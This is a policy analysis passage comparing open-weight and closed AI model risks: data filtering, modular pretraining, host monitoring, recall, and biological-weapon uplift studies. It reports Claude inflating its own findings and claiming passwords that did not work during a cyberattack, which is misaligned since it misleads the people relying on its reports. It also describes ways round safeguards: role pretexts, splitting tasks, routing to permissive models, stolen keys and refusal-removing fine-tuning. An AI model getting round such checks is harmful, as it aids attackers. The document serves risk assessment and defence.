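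A model's access to a search tool may matter less than it seems to, because a person can find and read the same dangerous passage without the model, which limits how much the model helps. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, and that models with more expertise may also search better, although they know of no direct test in large models. But a novice who finds a paper may not understand it, and a model might explain it to them.

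Filtering also seems to work only for certain harms. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that detailed scientific facts come from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove, but a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. If so, filtering could make an open model much less useful for biological weapons but would do little about fraud, because any model that writes well can write a fraudulent email. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

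Kim describes a different way to shape behaviour through pretraining. Researchers added texts in which AI systems behave well, and the share of misaligned behaviour in their tests fell from 45% to 9%. Part of the effect survived the developer's normal later training, but an attacker's fine-tuning would be a much harder test.

Filtering's success with biology also comes from small models. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the unfiltered version could answer about half the questions on the standard test, and gave none of them the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, and may also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues list both as open problems and note that filtering proved ineffective when OpenAI tried a version of it on gpt-oss.

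### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces one model with one fixed gap in its knowledge. If a company also wanted a version that knew virology, for use in a vetted laboratory, it would have to train a second model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both from one training run. Most of the team work at AE Studio, a software company, and two are at Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds small groups of extra weights, or modules, to every layer of the network, with one module for each risky subject. The part of the layer that GRAM changes then computes:

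core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*x*) + …

Here *x* is the layer's input and the core is the large, general part. Each *m* is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module is on and always learns from the text. The general weights learn from it only some of the time (half the time in the most realistic experiment). Knowledge of virology therefore builds up mainly in the virology module, which the developer can later delete.

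For this experiment, Roland and colleagues used a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering the subject out, and hardly affected general performance. In further tests on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering.

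GRAM removed a subject more thoroughly than filtering when only half of the training text was labelled by subject. After filtering, the model predicted text on the removed subject as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. With GRAM, the figure was 60%. Neither figure could get close to zero, because a general command of English helps a model predict any text. Filtering let the unlabelled virology papers affect the general weights. In GRAM, the virology module had already begun to specialise, and it seems to have absorbed much of what the model learned from those papers. Real training data is never perfectly labelled, so this advantage could be important.

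However, the attack in these experiments was weak. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood, and they expect that an attacker with much more data could recover some of the knowledge. Larger models resisted the attack better, but partly because it stayed the same size while the models and training sets grew. Nobody has yet tested GRAM on a leading model or worked out how it interacts with chatbot training. Anthropic says it has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so.

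Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the risky modules before publishing the weights and keep the full model on its own servers for vetted customers, but they didn't try this with a public release. A developer that wanted only the reduced model could filter its data instead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that this research might make open models safer and that whether they pose a greater risk should be settled by testing. His company sells closed models and helped develop GRAM, so it has an interest in both questions.

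### A difference of kind or of cost

Open release makes host-run safeguards optional for whoever runs the model. A closed model's host can run a classifier on every request, but the developer of an open model cannot make anyone run one. Developers could keep some control by holding a few of the model's layers on their own servers. However, Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and that nobody knows how much harder this would be with large ones. A model that works only with the developer's server is also not open-weight in the usual sense.

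Safeguards in a model's weights differ in how much effort they take to remove. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of them, so the most a defence can do is make removal sufficiently laborious. But once one person has removed a safeguard and uploaded the altered model, everyone else can just download it. A defence that stops 99 attackers out of 100 achieves little if the hundredth shares the result. Such sharing is more likely for some harms than others. Hobbyists who dislike refusals publish their versions freely, while a terrorist group that had restored a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses would have less reason to. People share jailbreaks for closed models too, but the company can find them on the same forums and respond.

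Deeper defences could narrow the gap considerably for harms that depend on specialist knowledge. An open model that never learned virology may even be safer on virology than a closed model that learned it but refuses to discuss it, because a jailbreak of the closed model would reveal something useful. But developers of closed models can also filter their training data, and they can keep their classifiers. With the same training, a closed model has at least one more layer of protection than an open one, as long as its host maintains that layer.

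Filtering also has a greater drawback for open developers, because they have to choose one version for everybody. If they filter out virology, vaccine researchers lose it too, unless those researchers can add it back themselves. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the host of a filtered closed model could connect it to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only.

Careful selection of training data is the only one of these defences that open developers commonly report. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, one from each developer. Six developers mentioned removing unsafe material from training data, in anything from a sentence to a full section, though some of them were describing data for later fine-tuning rather than pretraining. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported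 testing what its model could do after malicious fine-tuning. The others may have done work they did not publish, but Casper and colleagues think private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models.

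## Losing monitoring, limits and recall

A company that hosts its model can still monitor users, limit their usage, and fix or withdraw the model after its safeguards fail. Open release gives up these powers, and how much danger that adds depends on how much harm companies prevent by using them. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells closed models and is reporting on its own work, so its claims of success call for more caution than its admissions of failure.

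### What a host can see and do

A host's logs can link each request to the customer's email address, payment details and internet connection, and investigators can review them later. This history matters because a single request often looks innocent. A student might ask how to steer a small rocket, but weeks of questions from the same account may show that somebody is building a missile.

A company that finds misuse can close accounts, make suspicious users prove their identity, warn victims, and inform the authorities and other AI companies. For example, OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to a fake grassroots campaign in Kenya.

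### What monitoring has caught

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. It looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. The operators got round its refusals by posing as employees of a security firm running authorised tests, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked routine.

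The attack went on long enough to set off Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent ten days working out the attack's extent, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations. By then a few of the attempted break-ins had succeeded.

Some experts thought Anthropic had oversold the episode. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* reports that the security analyst Michal Wozniak called it advanced automation, not real intelligence. Anthropic did not name the victims, which makes its figures hard to check, and it admitted that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. These doubts are about how impressive the attack was, and even if they are justified, a closed model helped spies break into several organisations before its host stopped them.

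Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include espionage, fraud, surveillance and weapons, and the table lists five of them.

| Who used Claude | What they did | How the monitoring fared |
|---|---|---|
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and media outlets | The hacktivist worked for a month on access stolen from Anthropic's customers |
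| A French advertising company | Ran about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles | Anthropic removed the account before the sites had built a real audience |
| A Chinese app studio | Ran over 4,700 fake dating profiles, which chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks | No single conversation revealed the business behind it |
| A consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Designed a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The ban stopped the design work, but the system runs on a local model and stayed in use |
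| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Wrote guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success | Safeguards blocked many requests but not all, and the group already had a simulation toolkit that works offline |

Because Anthropic hosts Claude, it could see all this and ban the accounts, but it is harder to say how much harm the bans prevented. The fake news sites, for example, might have failed anyway, since most influence operations of this kind attract few real readers.

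### The biology cases

The September report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic does not accuse them of meaning harm, and some of the work could equally lead to vaccines or painkillers. CBS News says the cases were discovered partly because Claude runs on a closed system that Anthropic oversees.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not sell it. Some of the scientists had ties to military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities, but the operator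 returned within days. The operator then changed the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code for this.

Another researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, first Sonnet 4 and then, when the company withdrew it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the models gave limited help, mostly clerical. If that estimate is right, this case is the report's best evidence that a host's controls reduce harm even when they don't stop the misuse, because they left the researcher with weaker models.

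The classifiers let the other three projects through. One person had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete application for research on poxviruses in about an hour, which the classifiers allowed because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The other two projects involved venoms and toxins, which the classifiers were not meant to cover. Anthropic closed the toxin researchers' accounts because they were using Claude from countries it does not serve. It concluded that no filter can reliably tell good purposes from bad ones in such advanced work, and that it can safely offer these abilities only to users it has vetted. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot restrict the model to vetted users.

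### What hosts miss

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they do not show what share of misuse it catches. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, reports that in another case a single hacker used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to hack at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS Research learned of the attacks from a copy of the hacker's working directory.

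Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes a similar discovery. One developer used a commercial AI programming tool from ByteDance to write VoidLink, an advanced piece of malware with over 88,000 lines of code, in under a week. Check Point first thought a team had written it, and realised how it was made only after the developer accidentally exposed the project's planning documents. The companies hosting the models may also have noticed these users, but outsiders found them without relying on those companies.

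Splitting a project into small pieces is a common way to avoid detection. When an Iranian user asked Claude for spying tools, it refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into ordinary-looking programming tasks over several sessions.

Some customers use a service with "zero data retention", meaning the host does not keep their requests. A hospital might want this to protect its patients' privacy, but the platform in the chikungunya case used it to hide what its customers were asking.

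Attackers also steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. The thief can then use the model for free under the victim's name. The French-speaking hacktivist in the table built a tool that switched between stolen keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. A company can cancel a key once someone notices the theft, but in one extortion campaign the attackers used a single stolen key for about three weeks.

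### Limits on use

Usage caps, which Harris values, work well against someone with one account but badly against someone with thousands, as the largest case in Anthropic's September report shows. The company says people affiliated with Alibaba sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day at the peak, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 850 per account, so even a cap of 1,000 a day might not have slowed them down. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators moved their traffic to another.

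Caps therefore make large-scale misuse harder, because the user has to keep finding new accounts. But running a private copy requires buying or renting hardware, and for a criminal with a supply of stolen payment cards, the accounts may be cheaper.

Speed can also reveal misuse. At its peak, GTG-1002 sustained several operations a second, which no human could do, and Anthropic took this as proof that Claude was carrying out most of the attack on its own. Anthropic's limits evidently did not prevent the burst, but the company could see it in its records. If the attackers had run a model on a private machine, nobody else would have seen it.

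### Does fear of being watched keep attackers away?

Monitoring might protect people mainly by discouraging attackers from using closed models. Joshua Saxe's 2026 blog post *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that monitoring deterred them until recently. Saxe says attackers could open fake accounts and talk a closed model into helping, but they knew that the company kept records. If the company discovered them later, defenders would learn their methods, aims and targets.

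Saxe thinks the risk of exposure helped limit attackers' use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Then the Chinese developer Z.AI released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Saxe cites users who found it as good or nearly as good as the leading closed models, and points out that an attacker can run it where nobody is monitoring its use.

Evidence from before GLM-5.2 only partly supports Saxe's argument. In early 2026 Check Point Research found criminals of every skill level looking into running their own models, partly for privacy and to avoid bans, as he would expect. But most stayed with commercial models because the ones they could run themselves performed worse. A seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive". GTG-1002 and the other groups in Anthropic's reports also accepted the risk of exposure by using Claude.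 However, attackers who were too frightened to use Claude at all would not appear in Anthropic's records, so we can't tell from its cases how many people monitoring deterred.

Attackers have since used open models in serious operations. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and gained access to or took data from 10 of them. Thirteen operations used GLM-5.2 and 12 used versions of DeepSeek V4.

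In a second case, Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an attacker who used DeepSeek Flash for over two weeks against a telecoms company and organisations on its network. Researchers uncovered the attack because the attacker had left more than 70 session transcripts in a folder open to the internet.

Both cases fit Saxe's prediction, but neither shows that the attackers chose these models for privacy. The models did not refuse the attackers' requests, which is a reason to prefer them even when a host is watching. Claude is also officially unavailable in China, where the attackers may well have been based. And if the attackers rented access to hosted copies of the models, the hosts could still have observed them.

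Attackers who want privacy can get some of it without an open model. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI server. An automated attack tool found the decoy and sent it a full set of instructions for breaking into other systems. The tool's operators could stay anonymous, avoid bans and leave the bill to someone else by using a stranger's server or a stolen key. The decoy received over 127,000 outside requests, most from people searching for usable models, trying stolen keys or looking for exposed settings files.

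The evidence suggests that attackers dislike being monitored and will go to some trouble to avoid it, but that many will accept it to use a better model. As open models improve, fewer attackers will have to accept monitoring. Saxe wants defenders to get wider access to the best models, including closed ones, even if some attackers get access too. He does not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights.

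### Watched open models and stolen closed ones

Commercial hosts of open models can keep the same logs as Anthropic, and people use these hosts partly because hardware is expensive. Saxe estimates that running GLM-5.2 privately takes eight H200s, which are high-end AI processors. A reader commented under his post that attackers may have been slow to adopt DeepSeek's models because the models were hard to run and using someone else's copy risked monitoring.

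People who use a hosted open model may have less privacy than they think. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days from customers who thought they were using Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic believes has links to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance camera data about a single person and unknowingly shared it with Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so it is not a neutral source.

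But a ban is less effective when the weights are public. If the host of an open model bans a customer, the customer can run the same model through another host or on a private machine. Someone banned by Anthropic has to return under a false name or use a different model. Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to privately run models, and Check Point has already seen a few people on forums offering to use theirs to answer forbidden requests.

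Closed weights can also leak, as those of the first LLaMA did in 2023. Meta had already sent copies to researchers outside the company, which made a leak more likely than for a model that never left the developer's servers. Criminals also target models kept on those servers. In 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal who wanted access to an unreleased Claude model attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic says the attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the model without success. A developer could not recall stolen weights any more than published ones, although fewer people would have a copy.

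### What recall is worth

Withdrawing a closed model stops people from using it, but does not undo what they have already done with it. The Malian surveillance system could run without Claude once the consultant had built it. Other companies can also train their own models on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 that it attributes to Alibaba, and says that Alibaba used material collected from Claude to train three generations of its Qwen models. Withdrawing the older Claude models would not remove what Qwen had learned from them, and distillation does not transfer Claude's safeguards along with its abilities. Because Alibaba publishes open-weight models, abilities can spread this way from closed models to open ones without anyone stealing the weights.

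Even so, being able to withdraw a model has some value, because tests before release cannot rule out every danger. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

An example with invented numbers shows how much this power might be worth. A developer is choosing between open and closed release for two periods. Open release would bring society a benefit of 12 in each period, and closed release a benefit of 10. There is a 1 in 10 chance that someone discovers a danger at the end of the first period. The danger would cost 50 in the second period unless the developer withdrew the model, which only a closed developer can do. The expected results are:

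Open: 12 + 12 − (0.1 × 50) = 19

Closed: 10 + (0.9 × 10) = 19

The power to withdraw the model exactly makes up for the lower benefit. If *p* is the chance of discovering a danger and *L* is the loss it would cause, open release comes out ahead whenever *p* × (*L* − 10) is less than 4. The 4 is the extra benefit of openness over both periods, and the 10 is the benefit that a closed developer gives up when it withdraws the model. Small changes to the assumptions break the tie:

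| Change to the example | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 19 |
| The danger would cost 100 instead of 50 | 14 | 19 |
| A rival openly releases an equal model anyway | 19 | 14 |
| There is a 1 in 5 chance that thieves already have the closed weights | 19 | 18 |

A larger possible loss favours closed release, which is why irreversibility matters most for the most serious harms. A rival's open release weakens the case for closed release. The closed developer still withdraws its model when the danger appears, but the harm happens through the rival's model, so the expected loss of 5 is also subtracted from the total for closed release. This row assumes that a second open model would not add to the harm and that the rival's model would not reduce the benefit of the developer's model. The row for theft assumes that thieves would do as much damage as the general public, which probably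 overstates the damage.

A developer can also do better than 19 by starting closed and publishing the weights in the second period if nobody has found a danger. The expected result is then 10 + (0.9 × 12) = 20.8. The advantage depends on someone finding the danger while the model is still closed. Some dangers might appear only once people can fine-tune the model without supervision, and a closed trial would miss those unless the developer let outside testers fine-tune it in the same way.

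## Biological and chemical weapons

Help with biological or chemical weapons is the most serious harm on Harris's list. A deliberately started epidemic could kill millions of people, so even a small rise in the probability of one matters. But the controls on closed models may not prevent this harm, and attackers may be able to get equivalent help elsewhere.

A model could help an attacker in four ways. It could supply information, such as which viruses spread easily. It could organise scattered facts into a plan. It could explain why an experiment failed. And it could help a beginner gain laboratory skills, such as keeping cells alive and free of contamination, which people usually learn by watching and practising. Most published tests cover the first three kinds of help, because researchers can test those without a laboratory. Nearly all the tests are about biology, and there is much less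 public evidence on chemical weapons.

### The dispute of 2023

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues reported an early test of an open model. Hackathon participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. They asked openly malicious questions of two versions of Llama 2, Meta's own and one fine-tuned to remove its refusals. Meta's version usually refused, while the altered one gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain the virus.

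No participants attempted the task with only a search engine, so the study can't show whether the model gave them anything they couldn't have found online. *Propaganda or Science*, by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, made this objection to the whole field. The blogger checked every source on biological risk cited in the policy paper by Seger and colleagues and found no good evidence for restricting open models. The best were statements by Anthropic about experiments whose data no outsider could see. The rest, in 1a3orn's view, amounted to one questionable experiment without a control group.

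*Propaganda or Science* also described Seger and colleagues as arguing for a ban on powerful open models. Readers pointed out in the comments that the paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were too risky, but one of the paper's co-authors accepted the criticism of the biology literature.

An author of the Llama 2 study also replied, agreeing that a search-engine comparison would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the study did not show that current open models raised the risk from non-experts. But the author expected later models to raise that risk, because a model can also serve as a cheap tutor, answering follow-up questions about an experiment.

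Another participant in the discussion answered that most questions to such a tutor sound innocent, so a closed model would answer them too. This seriously weakens the premise about controls. A host can block a request to make a weapon, but it has little reason to block a question about why a routine procedure failed. The controls would therefore stop some of the help with planning but much less of the help with troubleshooting.

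### Plans and test questions

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, reports a trial comparing plans for a biological attack made with and without language models. The 36 participants included experts, students and novices. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly higher than the internet-only plans and plans made with the other scored slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Plans made with the models had major flaws. However, participants used ordinary public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the trial is weaker evidence about open models without refusals.

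OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 the same year used a research version with weaker safeguards. Fifty experts and 50 students took part. The model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, compared with using the internet alone. Again, the differences were not statistically significant.

Both trials used models that are now very old. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with newer models were about four times as accurate on biology tests as novices without them. Those with models beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but did worse than the models alone. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, with PhD-level biologists. Those with the model scored 0.64 on planning a catastrophic scenario, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though even the best plan was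 not fully workable.

So, at least on written tasks, the best models now give help that a search engine doesn't. This finding is about AI in general, not open models specifically, because the comparison was with no AI. It also doesn't show whether better written answers lead to better results in a laboratory.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with safety training but no scientific instruction.

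The participants had five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The models may have helped with growing cells, since 68.8% of people with models succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. People with models also tended to get further, and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

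Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI models made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderately lower success rate to one more than two and a half times as high.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing the core tasks. The result is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one.

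The participants' records suggest why high test scores did not carry over into the laboratory. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a novice would struggle to notice. Four in ten people with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

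The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. On the other hand, eight weeks of half-days is a short time for a determined person. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, because later models and more practised users may do better. One of the trial's two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI companies and so had an interest in the matter, though it had no authority over the design.

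All the models in the trial were closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the companies' safety classifiers were switched off, which makes the results relevant to open release. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year, anyone could have downloaded models of roughly this ability by mid-2026 and run them without classifiers. On this evidence, those models would have given a novice modest help at most. The trial doesn't show what the open models of late 2026 would do, or how much they would help a trained biologist.

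### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train the released model further but could not train one like it from scratch.

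The team first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to answer questions with the help of a web browser, using public and private biology datasets. They also trained it to find errors in laboratory instructions, using a dataset they made by having another model, o3, insert the errors.

They compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, without refusals. They also compared it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open models that anyone could already download. The table shows how the altered gpt-oss did in biology.

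| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how, by multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of making a biological weapon | Worse | No clear difference |
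| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests run with SecureBio | Practical and advanced biology | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because they had not fine-tuned the rival open models, which might also have improved if fine-tuned. The clear lead on TroubleshootingBench is still notable, because a tutor could matter most in practical troubleshooting. The version that OpenAI meant to release had the same lead before the team altered it.

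The same researchers also trained gpt-oss for hacking, on 264 puzzles that involve breaking into a deliberately weak program or decoding a hidden message. It hardly improved. It scored no higher than o3 on any test, and it failed every exercise in a simulated computer network unless it had hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and many of the failures came from general faults such as giving up too early.

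OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group decided that even the altered model fell short of this level. OpenAI then released the weights.

The study's closed baseline is o3 without refusals, which represents an attacker who has got round all of o3's safeguards. If the real safeguards stopped many dangerous requests, a real attacker would get less from o3 than the comparison assumes, and the open release would add more. The study therefore doesn't measure how much protection OpenAI gave up by publishing weights.

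OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and other outsiders to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. The older o3 already beat the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so the judgement seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally before the testing but did not reveal them, so outsiders can check the scores but not the judgement OpenAI based on them.

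METR's review was also narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. It did not consider whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss, or what might happen if, say, a biology company heavily retrained the model and published the result.

This is still one of the few studies to measure the marginal risk of a particular open model before its release. Its finding that the model added little risk is plausible for August 2025, but it can't be applied to stronger models. In July 2025, OpenAI had already decided to treat its closed ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can accumulate over a series of open releases, and they expect that even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues.

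### What closed safeguards prevent

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models from ten developers on biology questions that SecureBio's experts thought a model should refuse. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model came close to the highest rate. Because people can strip refusals from an open model, the gap is probably larger in practice.

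But it is easier for a model to refuse an openly dangerous question than to withhold useful help. In April 2026, SecureBio examined two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5, a closed model, with the company's outer filter for biology switched off. Three biologists questioned them for about 22 hours. The models usually gave general guidance and left out practical details, but a harmless-sounding reason for asking could weaken their refusals. In automated tests, the newer version sometimes gave a refusal and then completed part of the task.

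SecureBio thought this behaviour would probably limit the help novices got, but that experienced people, who need less detail, might still benefit. The newer version also scored 52% on 322 questions about practical virology, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a later closed model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, although it lacked judgement and still needed a person to guide it.

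These findings only partly support the premise about controls. A closed model's safeguards probably reduce what a novice can learn, but they do less to stop trained biologists with a plausible reason for asking. Trained biologists may be the greater danger, because they have the laboratory skill that the novices in Boston mostly lacked.

### Could attack outrun defence?

In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei responded to an open letter from technology companies, which claimed that broad access to AI helps defenders. He argued that biology may strongly favour attackers. He fears that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argued that defence would take years even if everything went well, and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

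The argument has some force because biological defence requires much more than knowledge. A model might design a vaccine as quickly as it designs a software patch, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. Closed models lead open ones by about six months, which is too little time to do all of this.

However, Amodei offers no evidence in the post that widely available materials would be enough, and he presents the asymmetry only as a worry. His critics can point out that an attacker also needs equipment, living material and practical skill, which a better model does not supply. When the dispute began in 2023, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists said in Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* that a chatbot fine-tuned for biology might be riskier than a general one,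 but that the physical work would remain very difficult. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, reported in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* that the gap between what AI can compute and what someone can carry out in a laboratory was still a significant constraint.

DNA synthesis screening is another barrier. Many researchers order DNA from companies, which can check each order for dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. These checks help whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. Screening is uneven, but a bill in the US Congress would make it compulsory. NTI describes the bill as the first serious one of its kind with support from both parties. Models may also learn to defeat weak screening. SecureBio tests this ability in a set of three tasks, on which GPT-5.5 and other leading models beat the typical human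 expert.

The blog post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open models good enough to help amateurs significantly would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of these come from a small extra chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like Covid-19, which the post estimates killed about 30 million people. An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 from such pandemics alone would require an increase of about 0.33 points.

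The post calls its estimate quite uncertain, because it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent people want to commit such an attack. The estimate also compares open release with a world in which closed models have very good safeguards. If people can still get help from closed models, open release adds fewer deaths than estimated. But even if the extra chance were ten times smaller, the expected number of deaths would still be 10,000 a year.

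### Models built for biology

Biological design tools matter as well as chatbots. These models are trained on DNA or proteins, and they predict how the molecules behave or propose new ones. Scientists use them to look for medicines and vaccines. Many are open because the universities that build them expect other researchers to check and extend their work. In December 2025, for example, the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, an open-source protein-design tool about ten times faster than the previous version.

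Figures published in February 2026 suggest that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. Using these tools has normally required specialist training, but that may change. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he expects people to ask AI agents biology questions, and the agents to run the specialist tools and explain the results in plain language.

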